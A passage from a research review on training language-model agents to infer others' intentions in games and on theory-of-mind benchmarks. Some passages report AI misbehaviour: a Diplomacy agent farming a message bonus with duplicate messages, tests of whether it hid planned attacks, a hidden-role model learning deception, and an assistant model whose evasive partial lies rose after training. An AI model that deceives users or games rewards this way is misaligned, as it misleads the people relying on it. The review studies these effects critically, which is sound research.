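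The trained model also wrote more about the other character's mind. The share of its statements about the partner rather than itself rose from 72% to 78% in the smaller model and from 78% to 82% in the larger, and more of the statements were about intentions. The researchers suggest that this reflects better inference, but they did not check whether the statements were correct. A guess that the other camper is freezing may lead to a generous offer and a high score even if the guess is wrong. ToMAgent is therefore good evidence that training a model to think about its partner in useful ways can improve a conversation, but weak evidence that such training helps it predict intentions accurately.

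### Tracking intentions without training the speaker

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a partner's intentions explicitly in the same scenarios, without training any model. GPT-4o proposes three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a starting probability. After every line the partner speaks, GPT-4o estimates how likely that line would be under each intention, and the system updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. It then adds the updated probabilities to the prompt of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which writes the agent's lines.

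The prompt also depends on how certain the system is:

confidence = 1 − entropy / log(number of intentions)

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the possible intentions. With three equally likely intentions, confidence is 0, and the agent should ask questions. If the partner then says something eight times as likely under one intention as under either of the others, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and confidence rises to 0.42. When confidence is high, the agent acts on the most likely intention.

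Tracking intentions raised Qwen's goal score from 6.71 to 7.32 over all scenarios, but only from 5.90 to 5.93 on the hardest. When Xia and colleagues instead told Qwen the partner's true intention on every turn, it scored 7.62 over all scenarios and 6.14 on the hardest. Tracking therefore gave about two thirds of the benefit of knowing the true intention over all scenarios, and about an eighth on the hardest. Knowing the true intention added only 0.24 points on the hardest scenarios, so most of the difficulty there must lie in deciding how to respond to it.

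Xia and colleagues give more prominence to the overall score, which averages seven measures, including the characters' relationship and what they learned. On this score, the tracking agent slightly beat the agent that knew its partner's true intention, by 3.45 to 3.38 across all scenarios. The researchers argue that uncertainty encourages an agent to explore and adapt. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the uncertain agent to ask questions, and learning new information raises the score. An agent that already knows its partner's intention has less reason to ask.

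The design also leaves the source of the gains unclear. GPT-4o is a much stronger conversationalist than Qwen, scoring 8.19 when it held the conversation itself, so any advice from it might have helped. It also played the partner, so it was inferring the intentions of a copy of itself and could have projected its own. The housekeeping agents described earlier may have benefited in the same way. A fairer test would compare general advice from GPT-4o with its intention tracking, using a different model as the partner.

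### Strong Diplomacy without an intention target

Language agents can also become strong players without being trained to predict intentions. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to play a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. Their main idea was to have the model choose orders one unit at a time. A player with ten units and 26 possible orders for each has about 140 trillion combinations to choose from. Choosing in sequence reduces this to ten choices from 26 orders, each taking into account the orders already chosen.

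The language model DipLLM trained on games played by an older Diplomacy program. A search algorithm closely related to Cicero's planner estimated how good each set of orders was, and DipLLM learned to produce the recorded orders, with more weight on the better ones. In a mixed field of Diplomacy programs, DipLLM won 22.3% of its games and Cicero won 20.5%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

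In this comparison, Cicero could not talk, and neither program could search ahead before moving. In a separate test, DipLLM won more than an equal share of its games against six copies of Cicero that did search. Choosing orders one unit at a time greatly improved the results. Against six copies of the older program, a fine-tuned model that chose all its orders at once won no games, a model that chose unit by unit without fine-tuning won 6.7%, and a fine-tuned model that chose unit by unit won 25.2%.

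DipLLM never learned to state what its rivals would do, but its training data depended on such predictions. The search algorithm that produced this data estimated the value of an order by averaging over the orders that the other six players were likely to give. DipLLM therefore learned which moves were good replies to likely behaviour, but its training data did not include the predictions themselves. That may be enough in games without messages against familiar programs, but it does not train the model to revise its assessment of a player based on what that player has said.

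### What an agent learns from winning territory

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, on the full game, including messages. The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre gained and lost 1 for each centre lost, with a bonus for being ahead of its starting position. It also earned 0.02 points for every message sent while players were planning moves. The reward did not depend on what other players intended. The agent improved in only one of the two training runs.

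Yan and colleagues used two methods to generate hypotheses from the transcripts about how the agent's behaviour changed over the successful run. In the first, language models summarised the games and proposed trends. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate and often recognisable concepts, to find features of the text that became more or less common during training.

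To test the hypotheses, they showed 32 people pairs of short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. If a hypothesis describes a real and visible change, knowing it should help people choose. These are the results for the hypotheses closest to intention and deception, along with the most successful one:

| Behaviour said to increase | Correct choices with the hypothesis | Change from no hypothesis |
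|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into spheres of influence | 100% | +52 points |
| Analysing other players' motives and incentives | 71% | +23 points |
| Reflecting on its own manipulation of others | 60% | +12 points |
| Using messages to hide planned attacks | 25% | −23 points |

The most obvious claim about deception, that the agent increasingly proposed peace just before attacking, failed the test because people did worse when they knew about it. Language models acting as judges also gave no significant support to a similar hypothesis, about proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers (p = 0.65). The only sign of growing deception with any support from people was the agent's reflection on its own manipulation, and that support was weak. The study collected 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, so a 12-point change represents about two answers at most.

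The agent may have become more deceptive even though the test did not show it. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, and readers can usually recognize a false offer of peace only by comparing it with later orders. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that short excerpts put broad hypotheses like this one at a disadvantage. Counting the promises that the agent broke with its later orders, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did for Cicero, would be a more direct test.

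The growing analysis of other players' motives is more relevant to intention inference, because it suggests that an agent rewarded for territory may start to talk more about what its rivals want. However, this analysis appeared in diplomatic messages, where telling Austria that its real interests lie in the east is also a way to get Austria to move east, and nobody scored it for accuracy. The agent also learned to send duplicate messages, which earned the small message bonus, and then began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. An increase in talk is therefore a poor guide to what the agent understands.

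### The missing comparison in Diplomacy

No published test appears to compare the same language agent trained on Diplomacy with and without an intention loss. The closest work, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trained models to predict the next board position in recorded human games without messages. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's orders. In the phases when units move and fight, its accuracy with one player's orders was just 1.8%. The model had learned much of how the rules work but could rarely predict what all six other players would do.

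Asking the fine-tuned model to predict the other players' behaviour as well raised its accuracy at forecasting the board from 20.8% to 22.9%. The same request raised the accuracy of GPT-6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model with no training on the game, from 7.5% to 11.9%. Both gains were small, and the figures do not measure how well either model played.

In a second experiment, an agent considered up to ten possible sets of orders, used a trained model to predict the board after each, and picked the best. When the model was given the other players' upcoming orders, the agent gained more centres as it considered more options, and with ten options it did almost as well as with a perfect simulator. Without those orders, the agent gained almost nothing. It kept choosing plans that looked good only because the model had mispredicted how others would respond. Good enough forecasts could evidently help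 an agent play Diplomacy, at least when it uses a search procedure.

Finally, Ni, Liu and colleagues tested whether learning to predict the board prepares a model to play. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to copy the orders from 1,000 successful games, then had it play against six copies of a program that imitates people. A game counted as a success if the model had at least as many centres after ten phases as it started with. The model succeeded in 47.5% of games without earlier training on board prediction, 55.0% when it had first learned to predict boards from 20,000 examples, and 59.5% with 320,000 examples. Copying 2,000 games without the board-prediction training gave 54.0%.

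Learning to predict therefore improved play, but the result doesn't show that predicting other players was the reason. The examples also taught the rules of the game, and half of the smaller set included everyone's orders, so the model didn't have to anticipate them. Comparing two starting models would separate these explanations, with one trained only on examples that include every player's orders and the other only on examples that hide the rivals' orders. If the second produced the better player, anticipating rivals would be the more likely cause.

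## Does the improvement hold against new opponents and in new games?

Training can make an agent play better without making it better at inferring others' intentions, because the agent may learn only the habits of the players it trained with. The landmark agents from 2018 learned only these habits, and their team usually failed when new partners left a different landmark free. Researchers therefore test for transfer, which is improvement on opponents, games or tasks absent from training. The smallest change from training is a new opponent in the same game. A new game is a larger change, because the rules and the information players hide are also different. The largest is a different kind of social task, such as solving a problem with a colleague, which may have no winner and no fixed list of moves.

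### Learning to reply

Xie and colleagues tested the smallest change, using Qwen2.5-7B in their game of hide-and-seek. They collected games between the untrained model and six programs, then trained the model on 9,600 decisions, each labelled with the correct reply to what the opponent did in that round. These labels are noisy. If an opponent goes left with probability 0.6, about four labels in ten give the reply to a move to the right. Over many examples, though, the model should learn to favour the better reply.

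Against ToM2, the most sophisticated of the six programs, the untrained model lost by an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training, it won by 2.3 as seeker and lost by only 1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, which was absent from training, the trained model won by 1.9 as seeker but lost by 14.7 as hider, or about 18 wins in 50 rounds. A hider choosing by coin toss would win 25 on average, so the trained model must have hidden in ways that GPT-5.4 could anticipate.

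### Learning to forecast

The labels for good replies did not include the probability of the opponent's next move. Xie and colleagues trained another copy of the model to predict that probability, using 2,400 examples from ten-round matches labelled with the exact value. The prompt gave the opponent's type (ToM0, ToM1 or ToM2), settings and starting beliefs, but not its current belief or the rules for updating it. On new matches, training reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.081 to 0.010. Always answering 0.5 would have given 0.059. The typical error fell from about 0.28 to 0.10.

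The model depended heavily on a description of its opponent, which players in real games seldom get. On new matches, its error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it.

Xie and colleagues then trained two copies of this model for another 200 updates, on the same examples in the same order. One copy always saw the description, and the other saw it only half the time. When the test withheld the description, the copy with mixed training had an error of 0.034, 32% lower than the other copy's 0.049. Its forecasts were better for ToM1 and ToM2 but worse for ToM0, the simplest of the three, and for ToM2 they were still not reliably better than always answering 0.5. When the test included the description, the two copies did about equally well.

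These tests used new matches against the same three programs, with the same settings, so no opponent was fully new. The model had to recognise a familiar opponent without being told its name, which is easier than predicting an unfamiliar kind of opponent.

### Adding the hidden state

Xie and colleagues' model forecast less accurately when it also learned to track what the opponent believes. They trained a version to write out the opponent's full internal state before giving the probability, with half as much weight on the state as on the probability. Its error was 0.098, about ten times that of the version trained on probabilities alone.

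The two versions differed in more than their target, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether hidden states are a useful target. A full state takes up to 37 numbers, so the second version had far more to write and more chances to make mistakes. Eighteen of its 600 forecasts were missing or invalid, and each counted as an error of 1. Without those, its error was 0.070, which was still worse than always answering 0.5.

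This version also trained under easier conditions than it faced in the test. In training, it received the opponent's true state from the previous round and only had to update it. In the test, it started from its own previous answer, so a mistake in round 3 carried over into later rounds. The researchers tried training it on its own answers to prepare it for this, but its forecasts got worse and they discarded the attempt. The version they tested had trained for only 50 updates, compared with 500 for the other version. A fairer test would put the hidden state in a separate output head, as described earlier, so that neither version had to write it out before forecasting.

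### Rewards for the right prediction

Xie and colleagues also ran several experiments with reinforcement learning. The largest was not outcome-only training, because most of the reward depended on intermediate steps. The model earned 0.95 for naming the opponent's next move correctly and, if it did so, another 0.5 for stating the right reply and 0.5 for playing it. It started from a version that had already trained on good replies, and learned from a fixed set of recorded games. The table shows its scores in live play, as seeker and then as hider:

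| Opponent | 100 updates | 300 updates | 600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that repeats wins and switches after losses | +29.6 / +25.1 | +34.8 / +30.0 | +38.3 / +33.4 |
| ToM2 | −1.8 / −2.8 | −0.7 / +1.2 | +1.0 / +0.5 |
| ToM3 (absent from training) | −1.4 / +3.1 | +0.3 / −2.0 | −1.2 / +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (absent from training) | −14.1 / −7.3 | −10.2 / −10.1 | −8.6 / −17.5 |

The model became very good at exploiting a simple habit. Against opponents that were also modelling it, it performed at about chance level. Against GPT-5.4, it got better as seeker but worse as hider, and lost in both roles. Xie and colleagues have no matching scores from just before this training, so the table shows how play changed during the run but not the full effect of the training.

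In another run, the model trained on new games against a frozen copy of its starting version, but it still lost to GPT-5.4 by 11.9 points as seeker and 10.4 as hider. Later runs collected new games several times during training, but showed no reliable gain against ToM2.

A further experiment rewarded the model for giving an accurate probability, with extra reward for acting consistently with it. After 120 updates, the model's stated prediction, stated reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time. But its forecasts in live play were worse than always answering 0.5, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, and it lost by an average of 4.4 points per match. The researchers suspect that the recorded games it trained on differed too much from the games it then played.

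### The missing live test

Xie and colleagues never used the models that learned to forecast from worked examples in live play, so nobody knows whether lower errors would help them win more rounds. The lower errors might not carry over, because the agent's own moves in the training matches followed a smooth pattern fixed in advance, whereas in live play they would depend on its forecasts. Even if they did carry over, the score would change only if some forecasts moved to the correct side of 0.5.

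Limited evidence comes from an older predictor in the same project. It had learned to predict the opponent's actual move, and a separate rule turned its predictions into actions. In live matches against ToM3, ToM4 and ToM5, the average score rose from −9.4 to +0.3, which is a real improvement but only brings it roughly even with its opponents.

### Unfamiliar opponents in bargaining, poker and Werewolf

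*EpiAgent* (2026) tests more directly whether training on beliefs helps against new opponents. Its agents, built on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, bargain over a price or play simplified poker. Each player has a private persona that encourages a particular style of negotiating or betting. Before acting, the agent writes a guess about its opponent's private information. Training alternates between improving these guesses and improving the actions.

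Training the agent to guess intentions requires no labels, because its reward for a guess is the log of the probability it would give to what it observes next if the guess were true. This probability is the likelihood used in inverse planning. Suppose the opponent refuses an offer, and the agent thinks a stubborn opponent would do so with probability 0.5 and an eager one with probability 0.1. Guessing "stubborn" then gets a reward of log 0.5, or −0.69, while guessing "eager" gets −2.30.

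For comparison, the researchers trained a version that also wrote guesses but learned only from the results of its actions. As the second player in bargaining, the full version earned 0.32 on average and the comparison version earned 0.20. In poker, they earned 0.09 and 0.03. The full version did better against all five opponents in bargaining and four of the five in poker. It had trained only against itself, so four of these opponents were new to it, but they were not very different because all ran on the same base model and had personas from the same short list.

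The agent did use its guesses, because its earnings changed when the researchers replaced them with random personas or with the opponent's true one. As first player in bargaining, the trained agent earned 0.01 with random personas, 0.16 with its own guesses and 0.20 with the true personas. As second player it earned 0.41, 0.43 and 0.51, so its guesses gave less than a quarter of the improvement over random personas that the true ones gave. A persona is a lasting style of play, which is easier to recognise over several rounds than a plan the opponent has just formed.

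*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* covers a wider range of opponents in Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out the wolves hidden among them. The researchers trained a team of villagers by rewarding it for identifying hidden roles and steering votes. The team then played 100 games against each of nine language models. It won between 72% and 96% of its games against each model, and did worst against Kimi-K2.5, whose wolves it was also worst at identifying. The researchers did not report how an untrained team would have done against each model, so these win rates do not measure improvement.

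Raters who did not know which team had trained compared trained and untrained teams in 74 matched games against five opponents. They gave the trained team a higher mark for reading other players in 32 games, a lower mark in eight, and the same mark in 34. The trained team averaged 2.25 out of 5, compared with 1.35 for the untrained team, so it still read others rather poorly. The training rewarded reading and influence together, so the comparison can't show how much each reward contributed.

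### From one game to another

Most research on transfer between games uses self-play, so that the opponent improves along with the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation, with a reward only for the final result. They then tested it on three new games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Snake, players steer around a grid, and in Pig Dice they decide when to stop rolling. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead the other about which statement is true. The table shows the percentage of games won:

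| Version | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary instruction-trained model | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 |
| Trained on poker | 27.7 | 98.8 | 81.6 |
| Trained on negotiation | 26.4 | 98.6 | 82.8 |
| Trained on all three | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 |

Training on all three games raised the win rate in Truth and Deception by 34 points over the base model. Most of this gain probably has little to do with reading opponents. The ordinary instruction-trained version, which had no game training from Liu and colleagues, was already 26 points above the base model. Training on tic-tac-toe alone, in which players can see everything on the board, raised the win rate by 30 points. The base model's near-total failure at Pig Dice suggests that it could hardly take part in a text game, and any of the training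 games could have taught it to do so.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B on small versions of three games and tested it on harder related games, such as Connect Four after tic-tac-toe. One of the training games was Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% at a larger poker game and by 22.9% at a harder version of Hanabi. Its Hanabi partner was another copy of itself, so that result shows transfer to a new game but not to a new partner. The training rewarded results, valid formatting and short answers, but not working out what a partner meant by a hint.

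Yuan and colleagues also found that training against a fixed expert could ruin transfer to other games. A model trained this way on poker scored zero in all five other games, possibly because it no longer produced legal moves rather than because it misread its opponents. Liu and colleagues likewise got smaller gains from training against fixed opponents than from self-play.

### Hidden roles in new games

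The most relevant successor for intention inference is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games and tested it on three others. The model first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded wins and penalized unreadable answers. It played one seat, alongside frozen teammates and against Gemma-3-27B.

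In the three new games, the win rate against Gemma rose from 39.7% after imitation to 54.4% after reinforcement learning. This overstates the method's benefit, because He and colleagues report the version that did best on those games. Ten runs with a lighter training recipe, which they did not select this way, averaged 45.8%. A repeat of the main recipe reached 51.4% early on, then fell to 38.1%. Continuing the main run from 180 to 240 updates raised the win rate in the training games from 81.1% to 85.6% but lowered it in the new ones to 44.7%. A typical gain in new games is therefore closer to six points than fifteen, and too much training can eliminate it.

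The results become more informative when divided by side. These win rates cover all six games:

| Side and opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players, against Qwen3.8-27B (new opponent) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B (new opponent) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

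The model's skill at finding hidden players carried over fully to a new opponent, but its skill at hiding did not carry over at all. He et al. suggest that it had learned to deceive Gemma in particular. In the new games, the share of votes cast against a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%, so the gain was not only due to luck or formatting. Better teamwork could also explain it, however. In Werewolf, the player who can inspect others' roles shared the results more often, and villagers voted together more often, which can help a team find a wolf even if no member gets better at reading intentions.

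He and colleagues also tested the models in 17 competitive games. Ratings rose overall, but the gains came from hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, from bargaining. Ratings did not change significantly in other bluffing games or in games of social strategy, so the training helped mainly in games that resembled the training.

Two findings here conflict with earlier work. He and colleagues got weaker results from self-play than from a fixed opponent, and self-play eventually broke down, with the model writing until it ran out of space. This may be because their games involve teams, while those of Liu and Yuan have two players. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* reports that rewarding only wins is unreliable. Its average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 during training and ended at 0.38. He and colleagues may have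 got better results because they started from a model that had already imitated good play, but nobody has tested this.

None of these studies of new games trained a model to predict intentions. They show that rewards for winning can produce some transfer, but not whether training a model to predict intentions would produce more. *EpiAgent* rewarded beliefs but tested the agents only in the games they had trained on. The two approaches would be easy to combine by adding a listening loss like the one from Among Us to He and colleagues' training. Researchers would need several runs with and without this loss because the results vary so much from run to run.

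### Beyond games

Yuan and colleagues tested their models on a different kind of social task, answering mathematics and science questions in teams. Training on games raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 76.0% when the models debated each other, and from 79.1% to 82.2% when they cooperated. A single model working alone also improved, from 60.7% to 62.8%, so a good part of the gain may come from better individual reasoning.

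An analysis of failed debates gives some support to a social explanation. Failures in which models ignored each other or drifted off task fell by 11.5%, while failures such as bad formatting and repetition fell by about 7%. Yuan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the training develops models' ability to recognize intentions, and they support it with two examples. In Hanabi, a model considered whether a hint meant that it should play a card. In a team, it noted that its partner had not ended the conversation and considered whether the partner was unsure of its answer. They did not count how often models made such guesses or check whether the guesses were right.

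*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extended *SPIRAL* with rewards for the reasoning itself. GPT-4 graded a sample of the games, partly on whether the model adjusted its strategy to the opponent's behaviour, and the other games received the average grade. This comes closer to rewarding opponent modelling, but a model could earn the reward by adapting to an opponent it had misread. Feng and colleagues tested transfer to mathematics, general knowledge and programming, but not to social tasks.

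Unwelcome behaviour may also carry over from games. He and colleagues tested their model as an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. Over 240 updates of reinforcement learning, which followed imitation training, outright lies fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, but partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. In the games, the model had similarly shifted from false claims that others could check towards accusing players it knew to be innocent.

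Tests with people are even rarer. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, reviewed 113 works on predicting other agents, including 25 on language models. None of those 25 included an experiment in which a system or researcher chose a move, a real person responded, and the researchers compared that response with a forecast. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute, because people may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model trained on these conversations could learn that concessions precede agreement without learning whether a concession would help bring about a deal.

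Jiang and Wang propose an experiment in which a negotiating system forecasts how a person would respond if it conceded an item or defended its offer, then picks between the two at random. Its forecasts should be more accurate than both a forecast that ignores the chosen message and one that ignores the conversation. More accurate forecasts would not prove that the system negotiates better. In one of the two studies that met their standard, on a tutoring program, a model predicted learners' responses more accurately, but the teaching strategy chosen with it earned a lower reward.

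## Does theory-of-mind training carry over to unfamiliar tests?

Researchers have also tried to teach theory of mind more directly, by training models on the written stories used to test it. A model that learned a general skill this way should do better on new kinds of story too. Some studies have found such gains and others have not. Much of the disagreement arises because a model can use simple rules to answer the questions about many of these stories, without considering what the characters know or want.

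### Questions about beliefs and intentions

Most of the stories are variations on the one about the toy in the drawer. In an example from ToMi, a widely used collection of computer-generated stories, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The correct answer is that Noah will look for the sweater in the bucket, and a reader can work this out just by keeping track of where it was when he left.

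An intention question usually takes more than that. In a story from another collection, OpenToM, Simon can't stand pears but his room-mate Anderson loves them. Simon takes a pear from the pantry and puts it on the dining table. Suppose the question is why he moved it. He may have wanted Anderson to find it, or he may just have wanted it out of the pantry. Knowing where the pear has been doesn't settle this, so the reader has to consider what Simon knows about Anderson and how he feels about him. (In the full story, he means it as a kindness.)

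Hi-ToM is a set of questions about nested beliefs, up to fourth-order ones such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

### Rewarding right answers

Each question has one correct answer, so a simple program can check and reward a model's response. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had a model make 16 attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. Each attempt gained 1 point if its layout was right and lost 1 if not, and gained 2 points if its answer was right and lost 2 if not.

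Training compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question. If all 16 attempts have the right layout but only four have the right answer, those four score 3 and the other twelve score −1, for an average of zero. Training then makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. The program never checks the reasoning, so a right answer reached by a bad argument gets the same score as one reached by a good argument.

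Supervised fine-tuning can use the same questions. In these studies, it usually trains the model to give the correct answer without reasoning first.

### Large gains from small models

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. The questions came from stories in the style of Hi-ToM and from ExploreToM, which uses a search algorithm to find stories that models get wrong. Although the training included no fourth-order questions, a 7-billion-parameter version built for long texts improved from 17.8% to 94.5% on them, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o. This model also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, which was not in its training data.

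Lu and colleagues doubted that these gains came from reasoning about minds. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 85.8% on the fourth-order questions, which people find very hard. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its accuracy on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88% shorter. Supervised fine-tuning, without any written reasoning, brought the long-text model to 93.7% on the fourth-order questions and 81.1% on ToMi.

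GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when the researchers gave it the long-text model's written reasoning with the conclusion removed. The reasoning was therefore useful, but it may still have relied on a shortcut, since a written-out shortcut would also help another model.

### When harder questions become easier

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested transfer more systematically. They trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each possible combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, a collection of conversations that people join and leave partway through. Training on a collection raised accuracy on it by an average of 22 points for ExploreToM, 35 for Hi-ToM and 65 for FANToM. On OpenToM, which none of them had trained on, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for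 the untrained model when it reasoned before answering.

Training did little to help the models answer a new type of question, even about familiar conversations. Four of the models had trained on FANToM's two-choice questions about false beliefs and answered more than 90% of those questions correctly. When they had to list which characters knew a fact or could answer a question, they scored between 40.9% and 44.0%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

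The oddest results came from training on different orders of question in Hi-ToM:

| Trained on | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First-order only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The untrained model, like a person, generally did worse on higher-order questions, which nest more beliefs inside one another. After training on first- to third-order questions, it did best on fourth-order ones, which it had never seen. Training only on fourth-order questions almost halved its accuracy on first-order ones. Learning to track what each character believes should not have made it worse at the simplest questions. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned to exploit a pattern in how a program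 generates the stories.

### Answering without reading minds

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a pattern that could explain these results. In one Hi-ToM story, Jackson, Benjamin, Charlotte and two others are in a cellar with some corn in a blue chest. Jackson leaves, Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate, and the others then leave one by one, with Benjamin last. The question is where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is, and the answer is the blue chest, where it was when Jackson left.

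A model can answer most of Hi-ToM's questions by ignoring everyone except the first person named in the question and giving the object's location when that person left. This rule is no harder to apply when the question names four people instead of two. According to Zhong and colleagues, it gives the right answer to 95% of all the questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

The rule fails if the question is reversed to ask where Benjamin thinks Jackson thinks the corn is. Benjamin saw Jackson leave before Charlotte moved the corn, so the correct answer is the blue chest, but the rule would give the green crate. A test with many questions like this would distinguish a model that tracks the characters' beliefs from one that uses the rule.

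Zhong and colleagues then audited eight collections of theory-of-mind questions. They showed a language model a sample of questions with their answers and asked it to suggest shortcuts. They turned each suggestion into a small program and ran it on other questions from the same collection. A suggestion counted as a shortcut if its program beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 points. They also checked for statistical links between the right answers and superficial features, such as the length of an option.

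Hi-ToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM failed the audit. In ExploreToM, the answer to a question about rooms is usually the only or most prominent room in the story, and the answer to a question about containers is usually the last container mentioned. Guessing by these two rules gets 87% of the questions right. In FANToM's two-choice questions about facts, an option saying that the text does not provide the information is always wrong.

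Two rules about the first and last containers in the story are enough to score 75% on ToMi. Lu and colleagues' trained model scored 81.1%, only about six points more, so its apparent transfer to a new collection may largely come from learning similar rules. All of their training and test questions came from collections that failed the audit or were generated in the same way.

The audit can show that a collection has a shortcut but cannot rule one out. OpenToM, ToMATO and two collections that include video passed, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these collections may contain shortcuts the language model did not identify.

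### Are intention questions safer?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that intention questions are harder to answer with shortcuts than belief questions that a reader can answer by tracking people and objects. This may be because the answer to a belief question in a generated story about moving objects is nearly always a place named in the text. Which place depends on when somebody left, so a rule about the order of events can often find it. A character's motive for moving an object can't be located in the text this way.

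The evidence for this conclusion is fairly thin because the researchers compared whole collections of questions instead of types of question. The four collections that passed include questions about intentions or attitudes, but also questions about beliefs. OpenToM passed even though most of its questions are about where things are and how full or accessible their containers have become. How its stories were written may matter as much as what its questions are about. Auditing each type of question separately would be a better test.

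Models can also do well on intention questions without having a robust skill. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 questions designed to defeat shortcuts, 243 of them about intentions. People answered 90% of the intention questions correctly, OpenAI's o3 answered 38% and GPT-5 answered 26%. On ToMBench, an older and easier test, o3 answered 85% of the intention questions correctly.

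Some of the new answers are debatable, however. In one published example, a woman loves rainforests and her mother prefers museums. The official answer is that the woman would most likely invite a man called Ethan on a trip to a museum, although the story does not connect him with her mother's tastes. Trained human annotators mostly agreed with the official answers, so disputed questions probably don't explain the whole gap. But GPT-5's score is about what random guessing among four options would give, and a score that low is partly a reason to check the questions.

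### Training on cleaner stories

Zhong and colleagues next trained Qwen2.5-7B on collections that had passed their audit. When trained on OpenToM using reinforcement learning and written reasoning, the model answered 89.1% of new OpenToM questions correctly, compared with 83.1% after supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone. The two methods did equally well on first-order questions, but reinforcement learning scored ten points higher on second-order ones.

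It also led by 11 points on questions about a character's attitude to what someone else had done, the closest thing in OpenToM to an intention question. A model trained with reinforcement learning to answer without reasoning first got 36% of these questions right, the same as before training. Written reasoning therefore seems to have been especially useful for questions that require more than tracking objects.

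The researchers also changed story details in ways that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". These changes lowered accuracy on OpenToM by 7.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The first model was evidently more sensitive to the details that determined the answer.

The main test of transfer is whether this training helps with other test collections. The table compares all three studies' results for versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, reinforcement learning includes written reasoning, and an asterisk marks a test that failed the audit.

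| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM style and ExploreToM | ToMi* | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, in seven combinations | OpenToM | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% | Not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM* | 43.6% | 35.3% | 34.2% |
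| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% | 56.8% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM* | 62.0% | 71.0% | 63.5% |

Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised scores on both of the other collections, but supervised fine-tuning did not do so reliably. Zhong and colleagues present this as evidence that the skill itself carried over. However, the larger gain was on ExploreToM, one of the collections they had flagged.

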